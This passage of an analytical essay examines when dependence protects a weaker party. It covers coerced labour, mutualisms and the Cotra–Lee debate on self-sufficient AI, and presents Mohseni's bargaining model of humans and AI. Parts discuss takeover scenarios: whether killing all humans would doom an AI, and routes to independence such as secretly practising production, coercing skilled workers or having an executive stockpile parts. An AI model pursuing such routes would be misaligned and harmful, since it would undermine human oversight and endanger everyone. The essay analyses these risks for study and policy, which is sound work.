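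If a worker becomes more productive for her present employer without becoming more attractive to anyone else, V rises but U does not. Her employer then demands more effort and uses more force, which leaves her worse off. Making oneself more valuable to the strong is one of Emerson's ways to improve the balance of power, but it can backfire for people whom the strong can coerce. In the model, such workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that only their employer can use, and even to sabotage his equipment.

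The outside option also depends on how other employers behave. Some runaways reach a town, but others end up working for another landlord. If half of them do, and their new landlord uses as much force as the first, the value of running away falls by the full amount of that force. Coercion by one landlord therefore makes it easier for his neighbours to coerce their own workers.

These results depend on the employer being unable to see how hard people work. If he could order the right amount of effort and check it, the amount of force he used would not depend on prices or on the worker's alternatives. In the model, force is also each employer's private choice, although serfdom and slavery usually relied on laws and courts.

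### Prosecuting workers in a boom

Coercion of this kind continued after serfdom. Until 1875, Master and Servant law made it a crime for a British worker to leave a job before the contract ended, and the employer could prosecute. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) used these prosecutions to study what employers did when they suddenly needed workers more.

Employers might prosecute workers more in a boom because they need them, but bad relations between workers and employers could also affect both output and prosecutions. Naidu and Yuchtman therefore looked at changes in textile, iron and coal prices that came from outside the local labour market. When the price of coal rises, mine owners want more miners, whatever their relations with the ones they have. In all three industries, increases in demand led to more prosecutions. British employers could attract workers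 in other ways, such as by raising wages, but they also used the courts more as their need for workers grew.

After criminal penalties ended, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and they responded more to changes in the demand for labour. This suggests that the penalties had held wages down by making it dangerous to leave for a better offer.

Naidu and Yuchtman argued that the law gave some workers steadier wages in return for lower ones, so workers were not necessarily worse off under it. An employer can afford to pay more than the going rate in a slump only if workers don't leave as soon as other employers offer more, and the threat of prosecution made workers' promises to stay believable. Unlike serfs, these workers may have had some reason to accept their contracts.

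The finding about booms is also less certain than it first looked. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the study's regression tables and then varied the method. The results held up in half the checks, and the test statistics were on average 74 per cent as large as the originals. The results were sensitive to allowing each region its own ups and downs from year to year, and to a comparison with prosecutions for other offences. The comparison matters because a boom might fill the courts for reasons unrelated to employers' need for labour.

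Even if the finding is right, prosecutions are an imperfect measure of coercion. In a boom, more workers are tempted to break their contracts, so prosecutions can rise even if employers are no harsher towards each worker who leaves. And a law that frightened every worker into staying would coerce them without producing any prosecutions.

### Partners that cannot leave

Many pairs of species need each other. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism if both species do better with it than without it, which they usually measure by survival and reproduction. Plants and bacteria have no motives, but the comparison with people is useful because some of these partnerships have lasted far longer than any human institution.

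Soybean roots house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues put some of these bacteria in air containing no nitrogen, so they had none to give the plant. These bacteria reproduced only about half as well as those that could supply nitrogen, apparently because the plant let less oxygen reach them. The plant needs these bacteria but no particular cluster of them, and it controls what each cluster receives. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites this work to support the claim that a partner can keep another cooperative only if it can withhold something the other needs.

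Domesticated animals can't refuse to supply what people need from them. Farmers need cattle, so they feed them and protect them from wolves, and there are far more cattle than there would otherwise be, which is a great success by the biologists' measure. But farmers also decide which cattle breed and when they die, and a cow can't withhold her milk to get better treatment. By Emerson's equation, cattle would have considerable power over a dairy farmer, because the farmer depends on them. The equation is wrong here because it rests on the assumption that a supplier can refuse to supply.

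The mitochondria that provide energy in most complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. Hosts usually cannot live without their mitochondria, and as Mohseni points out, mitochondria have lasted. But they have lasted as parts of another organism, so they are a poor model for anyone hoping to stay an independent partner. Something roughly similar happens when a company buys a supplier it depends on.

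Even this arrangement can end. In 2016, biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It can get energy by other means in a gut with little oxygen, and it uses genes acquired from bacteria to do the one essential job that mitochondria still do in many similar organisms. A partnership more than a billion years old ended in this lineage after a substitute became available.

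Working horses went through the same thing much faster. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries had replaced them, so farmers bred fewer and sent others to slaughter. Owners had fed and sheltered the animals because they needed their work, and this gave the animals no claim to anything once the need had gone.

### When need protects

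The earlier account of what a strong party loses by mistreating a weak one has to change, because the strong party may be able to force the weak one to help. That account assumed that the weak party would stop helping, leaving the strong one with its outside option, O. Let F be what the strong party would get from forced help, after paying for guards and allowing for worse work, and let R be what willing help is worth to it before it pays anything. If the weak party can do no other harm, the strong party has reason to concede at most R minus the larger of O and F.

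Suppose willing help is worth 100 and the strong party would get only 20 without the weak one. If force is useless, it has reason to concede up to 80. If force would get it 70, it has reason to concede only 30, although it would miss the weak party just as much as before. Five conditions keep that figure high:

1. **The weak can withhold their help.** Cattle cannot, and a serf whom the law returns to his landlord can do so only at great risk. The Nambikwara families who left a demanding chief could.

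2. **Nobody can force the help out of them cheaply.** Force works best where someone can easily check the results. Slavery has been common in work that mainly takes exertion and rare in work that takes care, which the economist Stefano Fenoaltea attributed to the difficulty of using punishment to make people careful. Dominant macaques likewise had no way to force the trained specialist to work the levers.

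3. **The strong cannot replace them.** Substitutes include other people as well as machines, and a suitable replacement need not be as good as the original, only good enough at the price.

4. **Those who supply the help can act together.** Otherwise, a strong party that depends on all of them may still be able to ignore each one.

5. **The need lasts.** It has to outlast the time the strong party would take to find a substitute or a way of using force.

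The fourth condition matters even to people who already face coercion. In *External Threat as Coercion*, Emanuelson and Willer described earlier experiments in which one person could threaten five others, each of whom held ten points. He could punish only two of them in any round. Each time he punished someone, he lost one point but took all ten of the victim's, so he had a reason to punish two people unless everyone gave him nine points. The five competed to avoid being among the two who offered least, and the amount each gave rose towards nine points. Together they gave up close to nine tenths of their points, although punishment could have taken at most two fifths. In another version, punishment destroyed the victim's points, so the coercer lost a point and gained nothing by punishing. The theory predicted that the five would not compete in that version and that each would give about 4.5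 points.

A few individuals have leverage without acting together. Yeroen, the chimpanzee kingmaker, was irreplaceable on his own, and a single family leaving a Nambikwara band of a few dozen people would be a noticeable loss. Most people in large societies have leverage only if they can act together. That ability also makes it harder to tell whether the powerful are restrained by need or by fear, because a group that can organise a strike can often organise a revolt.

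The conditions can also work against each other over time. Scarce workers are hard to replace, which satisfies the third condition. But scarcity also makes it more worthwhile to invest in coercion, which weakens the second, and in machines, which weakens the fifth. The Russian peasants whom the magnates were courting in the 1550s met most of the conditions then, but they had no lasting way to stop the government from changing the law. Domar noted that serfdom, once established, could continue long after the free land that gave rise to it was gone.

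The party that needs help can also have others do the forcing. Leopold II used his private army for this in the Congo, and in principle people might coerce a small human workforce on an AI's behalf in the same way. In such cases, the enforcers must help willingly, and the conditions protect them first.

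## What does AI still need people for, and for how long?

An AI's need for people protects them only if it cannot replace them and will remain unable to for a long time. Whether these two conditions hold depends largely on technology, specifically on what AI systems now get from people and how soon machines could supply it. AI companies currently hire and pay the people who do this work, but an AI system acting for itself would rely on the same work.

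### From the mine to the data centre

An AI model is software that runs on specialised chips, often thousands of them in a data centre. The chips wear out and need constant electricity, and making new ones takes materials and machines from many countries. People do some of the work at every stage.

| Stage | What AI systems get from it | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Mining** | Raw materials, including very pure quartz for chips | Run and repair the mines, and do the jobs that machines there can't |
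| **Chip fabrication** | New chips, to replace old ones and run more copies | Adjust and repair the machines, often using knowledge that nobody has written down |
| **Power** | A constant supply of electricity | Operate power stations, mend the grid and make spare parts |
| **Data centres** | Buildings and network connections | Put up the buildings, replace failed equipment and connect cables |
| **Research** | Better models | Choose problems, direct AI systems and judge the results |

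The first four stages are enormous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited in the Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of the agreements are conditional, and the final cost could be lower. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure.

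It is harder to say how much of the physical work machines already do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discussed this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra wanted someone to map the whole production chain, showing what people and robots do at each step and how that changes over time. She guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute it. Lee suspected that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that the factories still need staff because the machines sometimes break.

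General-purpose robots are starting to take on some of the rest. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes robots made by AgiBot, a Chinese company, telling good products from faulty ones on a working production line. AgiBot planned to move into chip packaging and testing, the last stages of chipmaking, in 2026 and 2027. The company reported that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies only one to two weeks. If other factories can copy a working set-up as quickly, robots could spread faster than the time taken to set up the first one would suggest.

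PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but it may not be enough to replace the worker. With that success rate, a robot handling one part every ten seconds would fail about 14 times an hour, and a person or another machine would have to deal with each failure.

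### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2022 that losing a conflict with a much more intelligent AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied on its blog that an AI would doom itself if it killed everyone at once in a society like ours.

Its reasoning follows the physical stages in the table. Data centres take electricity from a grid that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break, so people have to make and install replacements. The chips last about five to seven years, and each step in making new ones depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. Much of what those firms know is in their engineers' heads, learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

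If each chip lasts six years and a data centre has equal numbers of chips of every age, half of them would be gone three years after the last person died. But the power would probably fail long before then, leaving even the working chips useless. So O, defined earlier as what the strong party would have without the weak one, is close to zero.

AI Impacts considered several ways an AI might get around its need for human help. It might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Even robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since people have such hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but there are many of them,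 in many countries, and it would need all the relevant ones to cooperate.

The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals and so wanting to survive. AI Impacts admitted that an AI might lack such goals, though it would then also have less reason to seize the world's resources. Still, an AI might kill people even if it needed them to survive, just as some people kill others and then themselves.

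One commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, but thought the post did little to show how many more. To find out, the commenter thought, we would have to imagine being the AI and try to solve the problem of running without people, and they expected this to turn up obvious partial solutions. They proposed starting with a person who has as much influence as we might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. Such a person could presumably stockpile parts or invest in automated factories.

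The two positions are compatible. AI Impacts gave a reason for an AI not to kill everyone now, and the reader questioned how long that reason would last. The best answer to the reader is that people would see an AI preparing to do without them, but this only helps if they would object. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, expected AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work, because this would make them faster and cheaper. If she is right, an AI would not have to build an independent supply chain in secret, because companies would build it openly.

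### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry.

Such a population would first have to keep itself running, with robots repairing power lines and the buildings that hold the chips. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. Over longer periods it would have to find new materials as old ones ran short, cope with its industrial pollution, and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

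Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have let it do as well as on what it can do. If people still build and maintain the power stations, an AI that could have learned to run them might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, since disagreements about how quickly AI will be adopted are important. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

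In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Lee's main reason for doubt is that physical technology tends to arrive late even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspected that repairs, human helpers and thin profit margins had held them back. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work too, but building enough of them and getting permission to use them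 will take years. Lee therefore expected 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the necessary human abilities and the hundred million or billion that would replace people.

Cotra thought that robots mainly lack good brains, as self-driving cars did. If so, AI research could quickly improve even existing robots. Lee thought that their bodies were inadequate too, starting with their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect that data to train robots. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

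Robot makers have been working on this. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that an AgiBot spin-off has made more than 15,000 robot hands, and that its newest model is the first in the industry with touch sensing over its whole surface. This does not show that the hand can do what a technician's hand does. Lee also conceded that hands might matter less than he had suggested, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable.

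He gave more weight to repair. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra asked whether, once robots had good enough bodies and production was doubling every year, we should extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he saw no similar rule for reliability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out is not worth buying, even if it was cheap to make.

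They also disagreed about which machines will do the work. Lee pointed out that for most tasks a simpler robot, perhaps one bolted to the floor, can already do 90 per cent of the job more cheaply than a humanoid. A person only has to bring it the box of parts. He expected companies to go on automating 95 or 99 per cent of each job this way and hiring someone for the remainder, because that is cheapest. Cotra thought specialised machines would take the easy tasks and general-purpose ones would eventually take the rest. She compared this with software, where engineers wrote special programs for arithmetic and chess, but a single broad kind of training later produced systems that could write essays, hold conversations and write code.

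If Lee is right, AI could keep needing people even after robots have become very good, because companies would have no commercial reason to remove the last few workers. But this need would be fragile. Nearly anyone can carry a box of parts, so each of these workers would be easy to replace with another, and an AI that wanted to be independent might pay to automate the last few per cent of the work even though a company would not.

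Skilled workers are harder to replace. Lee imagined the entire staff of the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving behind their machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies could profit by training AI to do what those workers do, so AI might already have acquired the knowledge. She added that by then AI might be good enough at learning to start from the textbooks, do the job badly and improve by trial and error.

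Lee wondered how large the profit would be, since automating a factory saves wages but may not produce more chips if the workers were not what limited production. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, so anything that made it easier to build new factories would be worth a lot. Lee accepted this but thought the main obstacle to building them elsewhere might be the knowledge that is hard to write down.

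His thought experiment also removes all the experts at once. An AI that planned ahead could learn from them while they were still working, and their employers would probably encourage it. So the experiment is better evidence that an AI could not manage if it lost these people suddenly than that it could not gradually stop needing them.

Cotra based her forecast only partly on robots. She also thought that very intelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and machines to do biological research that led to tiny self-replicating devices, and so do without most of existing industry. Lee did not rule this out, but suspected it might take decades. He noted that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet we still cannot build a bird.

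### Counting robots

Both named the number of humanoid robots as something to watch. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts that year's total at about 16,000, while the research firm Omdia counted over 13,000 (cited in Fortune, 2026). Output has since grown quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the year. The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

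If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built about 13 million by the end of 2033 and about 100 million by the end of 2036. Forecasters expect somewhat slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, while Omdia expects they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. To go from 50,000 to 510,000 in four years, shipments would have to grow by about 79 per cent a year. At that rate, makers would have built about 38 million humanoids by the end of 2036, which is roughly when Cotra's ten years end.

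So the number of robots alone does not make her forecast absurd, but these totals assume every robot keeps working. In the doubling case, makers would build about 51 million robots in 2036. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, only about a million would be working at any one time. This is why Lee was so concerned about repair. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot said its production and shipments showed it could make robots steadily and deploy them effectively. It called building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges".

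Most of the humanoid robots also do work that AI doesn't need. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data, and about 19 per cent to jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots worldwide between them. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids were useful. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72 per cent of installations in 2027, but their share would have to rise very fast to reach that.

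By contrast, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the same half-year, with more than 70 per cent for industrial and commercial uses. The two counts may differ mainly in how they define commercial use, since renting out dancing robots can also be classed as commercial. Cotra and Lee would both want to know how many of the robots are doing work that someone would otherwise have to do, which cannot be determined from such a broad category.

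### Research is a different matter

Automation has gone much further in AI research, where the work happens on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering puts the figure for September at over 90 per cent of code contributions. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of the code went into use without human changes. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting high figures because it sells Claude.

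The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* puts the next quarter's figure at more than 45 times the 2024 average. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but engineers are very unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in three months.

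In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research showing that well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey are hard to get.

A newer measure is how much of the work AI leads. Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). None of it was fully autonomous, according to *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026), so people were still involved in all the work that Anthropic measured.

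People now mainly supply judgement. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

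Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that the gap in judgement between Claude and its researchers is narrowing, but it does not show that Claude's judgement is better, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

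For now, human attention seems to limit how much AI agents get done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for instructions, decisions or approval from people. Anthropic has also hired more people as Claude has done more of the work, growing from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Each piece of research may need less human labour, but the company is doing so much more research that its total need for people has grown.

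One company's figures are weak evidence about the whole industry. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

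### From getting by to doing better alone

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Cotra edits, sets out a way to compare research with physical production, which is to consider how much an industry would still produce if all the people were removed. In farming the answer has always been nothing, because even the best tractors sit idle without people. Cotra uses the word adequacy for the point at which machines could first produce anything by themselves. Parity comes when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. Supremacy comes when output would rise if the people left.

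| | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Before adequacy** | 0 | 60 |
| **Adequacy** | 5 | 40 |
| **Parity** | 30 | 30 |
| **Supremacy** | 110 | 5 |

Adequacy in producing AI, which covers everything from chips to power stations, is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient. In the table, an AI at that point would still lose 95 of every 100 units of output if it lost the people, and its need for them would remain large until well past parity. But an AI past adequacy could keep going without people and rebuild, instead of eventually stopping for good. A patient AI might therefore accept a large temporary loss that it could not have accepted before.

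Cotra thought research was already close to adequacy and might have passed it. She expected parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including those for mining, electrical engineering and making chips. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

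Much of her disagreement with Lee is about this last step. She expects automated research to make physical automation fast, while he thinks factories, repairs and permits will take years however clever the software is. Anthropic likewise listed chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the possible limits on AI progress. If research speeds up before physical work does, AI will need chips and electricity more than ever, and the people who supply them could be harder to do without for a while.

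### How few people would be enough?

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thought that weaker milestones would probably matter more for policy. These differ in how many people AI still needs and whether those people need skills. In one, people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way.

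Cotra thought it plausible that a large AI population could run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thought it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs robots cannot finish are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do the work robots can't. People also have to climb telephone poles and crawl through tight spaces to connect cables, and one small group living in one place could not do all this.

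Cotra wanted to track the number because AI may not need willing cooperation from humanity as a whole. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a few coerced or willing helpers. Suppose 40 million people can do the necessary work. An AI that needs 20 million of them will fail if more than half refuse, but one that needs 4,000 will fail only if more than 99.99 per cent refuse. The second AI is in much the same position as the ruler who needs 100 supporters and has 200,000 to choose from.

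The number of people an AI needs matters less if their jobs are hard to learn. If it needed 4,000 engineers and only 4,000 people knew how to do the work, a few refusals might be enough to stop it. The last workers' leverage would therefore depend partly on how much of their knowledge nobody has written down, which is Lee's point, and on whether an AI could direct unskilled people, which is Cotra's question.

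Cotra also expected a period when nobody could be sure whether AI was self-sufficient. Robots would be everywhere and AI would be doing most of the research, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and it would be unclear how essential that work was. People might believe they still had leverage after they had lost it. The AI might be just as unsure, since it could not fully test whether it could survive without people while they were still doing that work.

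## Would an AI that needs people have to treat them well?

If Lee is right, AI will need millions of people for decades. An AI would then have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well, since a farmer has the same reason to look after cattle. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Mohseni built a mathematical model to study how much that power would help them.

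### Better off than what?

People could compare a deal with an AI to their lives before AI, or to what would happen now if they turned the deal down. Suppose a family harvested 60 sacks of grain a year until a powerful neighbour arrived who could divert their stream and cut the harvest to 30. They let him have some of the water and end up with 40 sacks. Both sides prefer this to a fight, but the family would be better off if he had never come.

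In bargaining theory, each side can count on at least its disagreement point, because it would otherwise refuse the deal, but it may still end up worse off than before the two sides met. In the model, people's welfare before AI corresponds to the 60 sacks and their disagreement point to the 30. If bargaining broke down, an AI could leave people worse off even without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni uses the biologists' definition of a mutualism, so the family and its neighbour have an agreement but not a mutualism.

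### How much an AI would pay

In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **x** | People's share of the resources (the AI keeps 1 − x) |
| **s** | How productive resources are in people's hands |
| **x̄** | The smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions going |
| **x_h** | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
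| **κ** | The AI's capability, or how much it can produce from each unit of resources |
| **θ** | The AI's independence, from 0 (it can produce nothing without people) to 1 (it loses nothing without them) |
| **α** | The AI's alignment, from 0 (it cares only about its own goal) to 1 (it cares only about people's welfare) |

People's welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

so it rises with their share, but each addition matters less than the one before. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a welfare of about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so people can reach 0.63 with a smaller share. That share, x_h, is 1/s.

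The AI's output towards its own goal is

κ(1 − x) if people get at least x̄

κθ(1 − x) if they get less

Consider an AI that does not care about people at all. If it kept everything, it would produce κθ. If it gave people enough to keep them working, it would produce κ(1 − x). It gains by paying them only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

People need more than x_h to be better off than before, and the AI gets their help only if they receive at least x̄. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

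θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

This condition depends on how easily the AI could replace people, as Emerson would have expected, and not on how capable it is. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but what it could produce without them rises in the same proportion.

For example, suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands (s = 5), and people can keep working with a tenth of the resources (x̄ = 0.1). They then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before (x_h = 0.2), and the limit on θ is 0.8. An AI that could produce 70 per cent as much without people would give as much as 30 per cent of the resources for their help, which is more than that fifth. An AI that could produce 85 per cent as much would give at most 15 per cent, which would leave people worse off than before.

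### What people would actually get

An AI willing to give people 30 per cent of the resources may not have to give them that much. Mohseni assumes that the two sides settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains, measured against what each would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution in 1950. Mohseni's version gives more weight to the gains of the side with more bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

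The next table continues the example on the assumption that a breakdown would halve people's pre-AI welfare, from 0.63 to 0.32, and that the AI would lose only their help.

| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | People's welfare, equal bargaining power | People's welfare, AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
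| 0.85 | 15% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | Nothing | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An AI with all the bargaining power gives people only the 10 per cent needed to keep them working. They accept because 0.39 is better than the 0.32 they would get by refusing. This is true even in the first row, where the AI could produce nothing without them. An AI can therefore depend on people completely and still leave them much worse off than they were before it existed. There is no deal in the last row because the AI would give up at most 5 per cent, which is too little to keep people working.

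Equal bargaining power helps people a great deal while the AI needs them. But their welfare falls below 0.63 between the second and third rows, well before θ reaches its limit of 0.8. In Mohseni's own illustration, the AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining together. The agreement stops restoring people's pre-AI welfare when the AI is about one third independent, although a deal that would restore it remains possible until the AI is two thirds independent.

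Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values for an AI with no alignment. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. But they do show that bargaining can fail to produce a mutually beneficial deal even when one is possible.

So far, the AI has lost only people's help when bargaining failed. If people can also damage it, the largest share it would give them rises to

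1 − θ + γ

where γ is the damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and people's help. This has the same form as the earlier expression for what a strong party risks by mistreating a weak one, (R − O) + H. The AI's need for people is 1 − θ, and γ is what it has to fear from them.

In the example, a fully independent AI would leave people better off than before only if they could destroy more than 20 per cent of its potential output. That gets harder as the AI grows. Damage that would wipe out 30 per cent of its output today would wipe out only 3 per cent once it produced ten times as much. Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests on this threat alone as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

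### Comparative advantage

The model leaves open whether AI will ever stop needing people. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) makes a well-known argument that it won't, or at least that people will keep well-paid work, even if AI becomes better than people at every task. The argument is based on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are best at compared with the other things they could do.

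In Smith's example, an AI could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor could produce only $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the doctor. Smith argues that cheaper computing does not change this, because a richer society will find more valuable things to do with it. As long as something limits computing power, and people do not use up that same thing, they will have work.

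The argument fails if AI and people compete for the same scarce resource. Smith worried mainly about energy, since the owners of AI might bid up its price until other people could not afford fuel or food. Having a comparative advantage in pulling things did not protect horses. He thought governments would probably prevent this outcome, and that the problem might never arise because chip factories are so expensive to build that chips may limit AI more than energy does. When he republished the essay in 2026, he explained that he had meant only that good jobs for everyone were possible, though many readers had taken him to be promising them. He favoured legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can take.

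Critics have replied that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good pay. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly objects that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks and earn a fraction of what they do now.

Comparative advantage shows that people add something to what AI can produce (in Mohseni's terms, θ is below 1), but not that they add more than it costs to keep them as well off as before. Suppose the land, food and energy that support Smith's doctor could instead run an AI that produces $300 in the same hour. If she owns those resources, she is still the right choice for the appointment. But anyone who could take them from her would gain $300 and lose only the $200 she produces. Smith's exception about energy is essentially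 this case, so he and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### Competition

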